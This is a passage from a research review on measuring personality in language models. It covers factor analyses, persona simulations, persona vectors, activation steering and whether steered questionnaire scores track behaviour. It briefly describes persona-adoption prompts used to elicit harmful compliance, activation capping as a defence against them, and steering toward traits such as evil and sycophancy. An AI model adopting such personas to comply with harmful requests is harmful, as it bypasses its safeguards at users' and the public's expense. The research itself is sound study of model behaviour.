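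Richer personas have produced a more human pattern. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* tested how 14 models predicted real people's questionnaire answers. The predicted scores reproduced the pattern of correlations between scales found in the human data but exaggerated it, even after the researchers corrected the human correlations for measurement error.

That kind of structure may come from what one model has learned about people. A novelist who believes that tidy people are anxious will tend to write tidy characters who worry, and a survey of the characters would find that the two traits correlate. The common cause of the correlation would be the novelist's belief, not anything inside the characters. We might expect a model that relies on such generalisations to exaggerate correlations, because real people depart from the generalisations in ways the model can't predict.

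In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) treated each set of a model's answers as a separate participant. They collected 401 sets from each of three GPT models and removed the unusable ones. The models took a 60-item personality test and a 42-item test of dark traits such as psychopathy. Each prompt contained both tests in full, so answers within a set could influence one another. They also varied the temperature from 0 to 1, so differences between participants in the main analysis reflected temperature as well as chance.

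GPT-4-Turbo gave the same answer every time to some items, which made factor analysis impossible. For GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, the first factor in the personality test consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items from different traits. A response habit whose strength varied from run to run could produce this pattern. The dark-trait answers did not have enough in common for a factor analysis. Peereboom and colleagues still found no sensible structure when they repeated the personality analysis at fixed temperatures.

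In people, honesty and humility correlated negatively with all four dark traits, at between −.33 and −.57. The correlations in GPT-4 were also negative, though mostly weaker, so someone who checked only these simpler total scores might have thought that the tests were working. In GPT-3.5-Turbo they were all about +.41, so runs that scored higher on honesty and humility also tended to score higher on the dark traits, including sadism.

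The studies from 2023 and 2024 used models that companies have since replaced, so they are mainly useful as a record of what researchers have tried. The absence of the factors found in human data across repeated answers is unsurprising for any generation of models, because repeats with the same weights and prompt start in the same state.

| Study | What counts as one participant | Structure found |
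|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | A model in its default state | Response habits outweigh traits |
| Zierahn and colleagues | A model | Four of the Big Five merge |
| *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* | A model | One component dominates across questionnaires |
| Serapio-García and colleagues | A biography with one way of presenting the questions | Scores for the same trait agree across two tests in some models |
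| Sühr and colleagues | A persona, or a conversation with a preset first answer | No five-factor structure |
| *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* | A model's imitation of a real person | Human correlations between scales, exaggerated |
| Peereboom and colleagues | One repeat of both tests | Mostly arbitrary factors |

### Simulated people who never change

Researchers and companies also use personas as stand-ins for people, for instance to try out a survey before sending it to real respondents. A simulated population can have a realistic spread of extraversion even if none of its members ever behaves differently from one day to the next. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, argue that this leaves out most of the variation in human behaviour. In their account, behaviour is a function of three things, plus noise:

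$\text{behaviour} = f(\text{attributes}, \text{identity}, \text{situation}) + \text{noise}$

The attributes are stable features of the person, such as age and values, and the identity is the one the situation brings out, such as parent or employee. A fixed persona includes the attributes but not the changing identity, so the model has to infer from the persona and the situation how the person would react.

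Harry and Feng prove that a simulation with fixed personas can't track how one person's reactions differ from those of others of the same type if neither the persona nor the choice of situation carries information about those differences. For example, two patients may both distrust hospitals, but one relaxes with a familiar nurse while the other stays tense. If both personas include only "distrusts hospitals", the model has no information about which patient will relax.

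Much of the result depends on the assumption about personas. A persona that included "relaxes with a familiar nurse" would violate it, and a long interview might well contain such details. Harry and Feng accept that the assumption is easier to defend for thin profiles, and show that a small leak of information allows only a small correlation with the person's real reactions. So extra detail might help if it records how the person behaves in different situations, but not if it describes only their type.

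They also compared simulated people with 1,667 Reddit users, each of whom had written three posts in different communities. Stable differences between users accounted for about 1 per cent of the variance in Big Five scores for the posts. With fixed personas, differences between simulated people accounted for 91 per cent, or 80 per cent when the prompt also mentioned the community. A version that selected an identity for each context reduced the figure to 29 per cent.

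People may still have stable traits, because the 1 per cent describes single posts. A questionnaire asks about general behaviour, which Fleeson found to be much more stable. The simulated scores came from the model's ratings, which may vary less than scores for real posts whatever the persona. The version with changing identities did not capture individual reactions any better than fixed personas did. Its correlation with what was distinctive about each user's behaviour in each context was .004, compared with .026 for fixed personas, and the study could not reliably detect correlations below about .04.

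If every simulated person keeps a fixed level of extraversion, extraversion is locally irrelevant in that population by design. A factor model might describe the differences between personas perfectly, but the data contain no changes within a persona to compare them with.

### Fitting the same model at two levels

Local homogeneity, the assumption that a population's measurement model also holds for each member, would let a researcher apply a factor found across models to the variation within one model. The equation from Meyer and colleagues shows how it could fail. Suppose models A and B both have an extraversion of 4 as the Assistant and 2 as the librarian, but model A has a response habit of +0.5 and model B one of −0.5. Their expected answers to an ordinary statement and a reverse-scored one would be:

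| | "I am the life of the party" | "I don't talk a lot" |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, Assistant | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Model B, Assistant | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Model A, librarian | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Model B, librarian | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Model A's Assistant gives higher answers to both statements than the other model's Assistant. Within either model, switching personas raises one answer and lowers the other. The answers therefore differ between models only because of a response habit, and between personas only because one character is more outgoing. A researcher who tested only the default Assistants would conclude that the test can't detect extraversion, although it does detect it in the personas.

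Published results hint at something like this. Meyer and colleagues and Serapio-García and colleagues both used 300-item Big Five tests with the same origin. Across 56 models, those that agreed more with ordinary items also agreed more with reverse-scored ones, and balanced scales had almost no internal consistency. Across prompts within some individual models, the scales were internally consistent and their scores agreed with those from another test. But the studies used different models, years apart, and neither compared factor loadings at the two levels, so they do not test local homogeneity.

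Sühr and colleagues came closer because they also studied variation within a model without personas. They set the first answer to one of the five options and let the model answer the remaining 59 questions in the same conversation. This let them fit the same factor models to differences between personas and to differences between conversations. The factor models fitted badly in both cases, and only the simplest ones produced a solution for the conversations. Comparing loadings makes sense only when the factor model fits at each level, so we can't tell from these results whether the two levels share a structure.

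Sühr et al. and Peereboom et al. both considered formal tests of measurement invariance but abandoned them. Those tests would have compared groups, such as people and models, and would not have shown whether a structure that holds across models also holds within each model. None of the studies in the table has successfully tested local homogeneity.

A proper test would give the same balanced questionnaire to many models, each with the same large set of personas and several conversation histories per persona. Researchers could then fit separate factor models to the differences between models, the differences between personas within each model, and the changes within a persona, and check whether the loadings were equal. A much simpler first step would be to use the data that Serapio-García and colleagues have published to calculate the correlation between ordinary and reverse-scored answers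 across the 1,250 profiles of each of their 18 models. A strongly negative correlation within most models, combined with the positive one that Meyer and colleagues found between models, would be good evidence that the same questionnaire measures different things at the two levels.

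## Whether changing the attribute changes the score

Comparing 406 characters can show that more extraverted characters get higher scores. To show that extraversion causes higher scores within a single entity, researchers need one entity whose extraversion changes while everything else stays the same. This is hard to do with a person. But if a language model's weights are public, researchers can alter the model or its internal state, give the same test again, and know exactly what they altered.

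How researchers would change the attribute depends on which entity holds it. If the weights hold it, researchers would train them further and compare the result with an untouched copy. If a persona holds it, they could change the prompt or the model's activations while the persona is active. If a conversation holds it, they could edit the stored keys and values from earlier in the conversation without changing the transcript. Changing the prompt is the least informative method, because the new prompt may simply be an instruction about how to answer. Changing activations appears to avoid this problem, since the input text stays the same.

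### How researchers extract and add a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues developed the usual method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). To find a direction for extraversion, a researcher writes some system prompts that tell the model to be outgoing and others that tell it to be withdrawn. The model answers the same questions under both, and a second model rates how strongly each answer shows the trait. The researcher then averages the activations at one layer over the outgoing answers, does the same for the withdrawn ones, and subtracts:

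$v = \bar{h}_{\text{outgoing}} - \bar{h}_{\text{withdrawn}}$

Because the questions are the same, their subject matter should mostly cancel out. What remains is the difference between outgoing and withdrawn answers, including side effects such as extra exclamation marks. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector to the activations as the model writes:

$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$

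Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose one had only two, and the averages were (2, 5) for outgoing answers and (1, 3) for withdrawn ones. The persona vector would be the difference, (1, 2), and steering with $\alpha = 0.5$ would add 0.5 to the first number and 1 to the second. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model towards withdrawn answers.

Beckmann and Butlin report that Chen and colleagues found seven persona vectors in two fairly small models, including ones for evil, sycophancy, optimism and humour. The vectors could be used to predict how fine-tuning would change a model's character, and adding or subtracting them also changed its character. Beckmann and Butlin also note that steering works best in a narrow band of middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones. This suggests that a persona vector does more than make certain words likelier just before the model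 produces its output.

The method works better for some traits than for others. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of models with public weights, found that some traits were easy to steer, some were already the default, and some resisted extraction. In one such case, the researchers obtained a working vector from a related fine-tuned model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) cautions that the vectors summarise a model's representations and don't fully explain the mechanism. A vector that raises an extraversion score may therefore be only part of what produces extraverted behaviour, or something that usually accompanies it.

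### Keeping a model close to the Assistant

Lu and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B along the Assistant axis, the direction that separates the default Assistant from other roles. When they told the model it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered as Qwen, a language model. After they steered it away from the Assistant, it answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

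They also developed a way to stop models from drifting. Activation capping leaves the activations alone unless the model's position on the axis falls below a minimum:

$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$

Here $v$ is the Assistant axis, scaled to a length of 1, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the current position on it, and $\tau$ is the minimum. If the position is 3 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds 2 units of $v$ to reach 5. If the position is 6, nothing changes. Lu and colleagues set the minimum at the 25th percentile of 912,000 earlier responses, which was close to the Assistant's average. They applied this minimum at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

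The test used 1,100 prompts that told the model to adopt a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. Capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose layers and a minimum that did well on these same tests, so the benefit might be somewhat smaller elsewhere. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a model's position on the axis affects what it does.

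The effect on a personality score is less clear, because the tests did not include a personality questionnaire. The closest evidence is an experiment in which Lu and colleagues steered two base models, Gemma and Llama, towards the Assistant while the models completed the sentence "I would describe myself as". Both models used more agreeable words, such as "friendly" and "kind". Gemma's descriptions also became less extraverted and less neurotic, while Llama's became less open to experience. So steering towards the Assistant could change different Big Five scores in different models.

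### Editing what a conversation has stored

Beckmann and Butlin tested whether the keys and values stored during a conversation carry the model's persona forward. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which the model had drifted into Aura, the apparently conscious companion. Without changing the transcript, they then shifted the stored keys and values by about 15 per cent along the Assistant axis, in 16 of the layers and only for the text the model had written.

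When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a language model every time. Another model rated ten answers to each of 12 other questions on a scale from 0 (the Assistant) to 9 (Aura). The edit lowered the average rating from 5.5 to 2.1.

Beckmann and Butlin describe this as a preliminary mini experiment. It used one model, and all the samples continued the same conversation, so they can't show whether the edit would work in others. The rating measured resemblance to Aura, which is not a personality trait, but the design would work well for testing one. A researcher could edit the model's stored states from the hour of jokes, give the edited and unedited copies an extraversion questionnaire, and know that any difference did not come from the words in the transcript.

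### Steering a Big Five score

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* tried to change extraversion scores directly. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B descriptions of the 406 characters, had it respond to ten ordinary requests as each character, and recorded its activations. They used linear regression to find the direction in the activations that best predicted each Big Five score.

They then gave the model ten statements, five extraverted and five introverted, and asked it to choose the five that fitted it best. As they increased the steering from strongly negative to strongly positive, the model's choices moved from introverted statements to extraverted ones. Half the statements were new, so the direction's effect was not limited to the questionnaire used to find it. But when the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no observable effect at any strength.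 Steering also made little difference to open-ended answers, such as a reply to an unhappy customer.

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, had much more success with open-ended text. They tested 14 models and searched for the best layer and steering strength for each trait, stopping when the text became less fluent. The models answered questions about what they would do in everyday situations, and GPT-5.1 scored the answers. In 11 of the 14 models, steering changed the scores more than a strong prompting method did. The target trait usually changed almost linearly with steering strength.

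The difference in results may come from the methods. The earlier researchers added the vector only at the last token of the input, whereas Blas and colleagues added it at every token the model wrote. They found that adding it less often weakened the effect. Their situations also resembled a questionnaire more than a customer complaint does, because GPT-5.1 wrote them from questionnaire items and each answer had to begin with "I would". A model that has become more likely to describe itself as outgoing will probably also predict that it would talk to strangers at a party.

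Steering one trait also changed others. These side effects matched the usual correlations among people's Big Five traits in only 46 per cent of the cases that Blas and colleagues could check. If a steering vector for openness also raises agreeableness, a higher openness score doesn't show which of the two changes produced it.

Questionnaire scores can change just as regularly. In *PERSONA* (2026), scores on a 44-item Big Five test rose roughly in line with steering strength, although conscientiousness levelled off, perhaps because the model was already trained to be reliable. Researchers can therefore change a trait score by changing activations, but the same result would appear if the steering vector only made the model more likely to agree with sentences containing words like "outgoing".

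### Reading a score from the activations

If questionnaire answers are so easy to shift, it might be better to measure the activations themselves. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* does this with a method called Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation, or PVNI. It extracts a persona vector in the usual way and has another model rate the outgoing and withdrawn answers from 0 to 100. It then finds how far the activations under a neutral prompt lie along the line from withdrawn to outgoing:

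$c = \dfrac{\langle \bar{h}_{\text{neutral}} - \bar{h}_{\text{withdrawn}},\; v\rangle}{\langle v, v\rangle}$

$\text{score} = s_{\text{withdrawn}} + c\,(s_{\text{outgoing}} - s_{\text{withdrawn}})$

In the two-number example, suppose the neutral activations average (1.6, 4.2). They exceed the withdrawn average by (0.6, 1.2), so $c$ is (0.6 × 1 + 1.2 × 2) / (1² + 2²) = 0.6. If the withdrawn answers are rated 20 on average and the outgoing ones 90, the model's extraversion is 20 + 0.6 × 70 = 62.

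The researchers tested three models with ten sets of reworded prompts for each method. PVNI scores varied least. For the extraversion of Qwen 2.5 7B, PVNI scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across rewordings, compared with 10.5 and 12.8 for two questionnaires and 15.3 for rated open-ended answers.

But the methods disagreed about how extraverted the model was. PVNI gave a score of 43, the two questionnaires gave 48 and 67, and the open-ended answers gave 59. A method can be consistently wrong, so stability alone can't show which score, if any, is right. PVNI also depends on prompts that tell the model to act out a trait. Its score of 43 places the neutral model between two such performances, which might not mean that the model is moderately extraverted. And because PVNI reads the activations without changing them, it can't show that they cause anything.

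### Whether the items move in proportion

It takes a stricter test to show that steering changes a disposition and not just a model's response to certain words. A single intervention should move all the items on a scale by the right amounts, change behaviour outside the questionnaire, and do both in different contexts.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, worked out what the right amounts are. If a treatment affects the answers only through the latent variable, its effect on each item divided by the item's factor loading must be the same for every item:

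$\dfrac{E(X_i \mid T=1) - E(X_i \mid T=0)}{\lambda_i} = \dfrac{E(X_j \mid T=1) - E(X_j \mid T=0)}{\lambda_j}$

Here $T$ is 1 with the treatment and 0 without it, $X_i$ and $X_j$ are the answers to two items, and $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$ are the loadings. Suppose "I am the life of the party" has a loading of .8, "I start conversations" .5, and "I don't talk a lot" −.6. The table shows three invented results of steering a model towards extraversion, in standard deviations of each item:

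| | Life of the party | Start conversations | Don't talk a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion rises by 0.5 | +0.40 | +0.25 | −0.30 |
| The model gives higher ratings to everything | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| The model reacts to party words | +0.60 | +0.05 | 0 |

In the first row, each change divided by its loading is 0.5, so the result passes and is consistent with a change that works through extraversion alone. The other two results fail because their ratios differ: 0.38, 0.60 and −0.50 in the second row, and 0.75, 0.10 and 0 in the third. But all three changes would raise the average rating of the two ordinary items, so a researcher who looked only at those items would judge every intervention successful.

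Human questionnaires can fail this test too. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied a version of it to data on later deaths and scores on a five-item life satisfaction scale, and found strong evidence that no single variable accounted for the association.

Steering studies don't seem to have used this test. Language models suit it well, because a researcher can ask the same model every item with and without the steering vector. Studies like *PERSONA* report changes in whole trait scores, which hide differences between items. Getting suitable loadings is harder, because loadings from differences between models may not apply to changes within one model. The best loadings would come from the answers of many personas in the same model, if those answers formed a clear factor.

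Passing would not settle the question either. If a model has learned which statements are most typical of extraverts, steering could change its answers in the right proportions merely by making it answer as an extravert would. To rule this out, researchers need to observe the model's behavior when nobody is asking about its personality.

### Whether behaviour changes along with the score

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared models' questionnaire answers with their replies to ordinary requests. They used eight open models and 104 real queries, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, people had rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking, and these ratings linked some replies to particular traits and values. Song and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to each reply.

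Two versions of a Big Five questionnaire ranked a model's traits similarly, with an average correlation of .77. The ranking based on replies correlated with the two questionnaire rankings at only .26 and .11. With only five traits to rank, the correlation for any one model is imprecise, but the researchers found a similar gap for ten personal values. People's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with, so the replies themselves don't explain the gap.

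The questionnaires' wording seems to explain part of the gap. On a 44-item Big Five test, the trait each item was meant to measure accounted for an average of 49 per cent of the variance in a model's answers. Song and colleagues then rewrote the items to make the traits less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The share fell to 24 per cent. This supports the worry that a steering vector could raise a score by changing how a model responds to trait words.

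They also tested whether the effects of a persona prompt carry over from questionnaires to replies. Seven models took on eight demographic personas, such as someone over 80 or someone left-wing. The researchers compared the resulting changes in values with human differences in a European survey, using a measure on which 1 means that the two follow the same pattern and 0 means that they are unrelated. The average was .60 for a 40-item questionnaire and −.03 for the replies.

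This shows that the replies did not change as the replies of real people in those groups would, though they may have changed consistently in some other way. Comparing models before and after instruction training is more direct because it doesn't require human data as a reference. Training changed both the questionnaire profiles and the replies, but the two patterns of change were almost unrelated (correlation of −.10). This result covers only four pairs of models and concerns values, so it may not hold for extraversion.

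Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied the same steering to questionnaires and to behaviour. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For behaviour, they used two gambling tasks in which a model decides how many cards to turn over or how far to inflate a balloon before it risks losing its winnings. They counted an effect only if it was well outside the range produced by steering in random directions.

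Steering models along directions based on descriptions of risk-taking people, or of personality profiles that go with risk-taking, changed questionnaire scores in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and test. It changed behaviour in none of the 40 combinations with the gambling tasks. Steering along directions based on the models' own choices in the tasks changed behaviour in all 16 combinations but had weak and inconsistent effects on the questionnaire scores. These differences remained when the steering was stronger.

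Directions based on instructions such as "flip as many cards as possible" often changed both behaviour and self-description. But when Kocielnik and colleagues removed components related to surface features, mainly large quantities, only 32 per cent of the effect on behaviour remained, apparently because the model had become more inclined to choose big numbers. They also combined a direction that changed behaviour with one that changed self-description. With the two pushing opposite ways, the models described themselves as more cautious while taking more risks, or the reverse, in 69 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

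For these four models, then, a change in the risk-taking score did not indicate a change in risk-taking. This may not hold for other attributes, since capping along the Assistant axis did change behaviour, as did the vectors for evil. The link between score and behaviour may also be stronger after training than after steering, since Kocielnik and colleagues cite a study in which models fine-tuned to make risky choices then described themselves as risk-seeking. Larger models' descriptions of themselves might also match their behaviour more closely, but outside researchers can't steer the most capable models because they have no access to the activations.

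An experiment on extraversion could follow *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026). For each reply in an economic game, that paper records another model's rating of how strongly the reply shows the trait, where the player model's activations lie on the persona vector, and the player model's choice, such as how much money to share. The choice in an extraversion experiment might be whether to continue a conversation that the user has let drop.

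### Whether the effect holds in other contexts

A person who becomes more extraverted should be more outgoing at work as well as at parties. The directions that Kocielnik and colleagues derived from a model's own choices had large effects on the task they came from, but only 7 per cent as much effect on the other gambling task. So even the directions that changed behaviour were closer to a tendency specific to one game than to a general taste for risk.

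Steering failed in a different way in Llama 3.3 70B, where a description of an extraverted character overrode it. This might mean the vector changed only a superficial tendency, but situations can overwhelm people's traits too. The evidence against a trait would be stronger if steering failed with descriptions of many different characters, including some who were only moderately extraverted.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that several personas share an internal scale for how much they like a task. In Gemma 3 27B, a direction found in one prompted persona also tracked the preferences of others, though imperfectly, and steering with it changed preferences. In the much larger Qwen 3.5 122B, a direction found in the Assistant barely predicted the preferences of a sadistic persona created by fine-tuning, and vice versa. Steering did not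 have a similar effect there. The results suggest that small models may represent several personas' preferences with one shared set of directions, while larger models may keep them more separate.

In *Persona Matters* (2026), steering changed the quality of short answers by an average of 0.172 in Qwen3 4B and 0.021 in Qwen3 32B, on a scale from 0 to 1. Results from small models may therefore overstate how much persona vectors affect larger ones.

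### What has changed when the score changes

Suppose an experiment passed every part of the test. A researcher adds an extraversion vector while the Assistant is active, and the Assistant's score rises from 3.75 to 4.4. Item scores change in proportion to their loadings, the model starts keeping dull conversations going, and the effect appears whether users want jokes or help with tax forms. Something inside the model would then cause both the score and the behaviour, but it would still be unclear what had become more extraverted.

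Someone who attributes the trait to the persona would say that the same Assistant, with the same name and values, had become livelier. Someone who attributes it to the conversation would say that only the steered conversations changed, since the Assistant still scored 3.75 in all the others. Someone who attributes it to the weights could say that the trait had not changed, because it consists of how the weights respond without steering, just as coffee can make a quiet person talkative for an hour without changing how extraverted they generally are.

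The researcher could also make the same internal change permanent. As Beckmann and Butlin explain, fine-tuning with LoRA can teach a model to add a constant vector to its activations. If that vector is $\alpha v$, the model's activations, answers and behaviour would be the same as under steering. We would describe steering as altering some conversations and fine-tuning as altering the weights, but we couldn't tell from the scores which had been done.

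Further experiments could narrow the choice a little. If the researcher removed the vector halfway through a conversation and the model stayed lively, the stored states or the text would be sustaining the change. Undoing the vector's effect on the stored states while keeping the text could show which was responsible. That would be evidence of a lasting state in one conversation, though a supporter of the persona view could say that the Assistant's mood was stored in the conversation.

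If the same vector also made the librarian and many other personas more outgoing, the weights would seem to contain one mechanism for extraversion that all the personas share. Each persona, or each conversation, could still have its own level of the trait.
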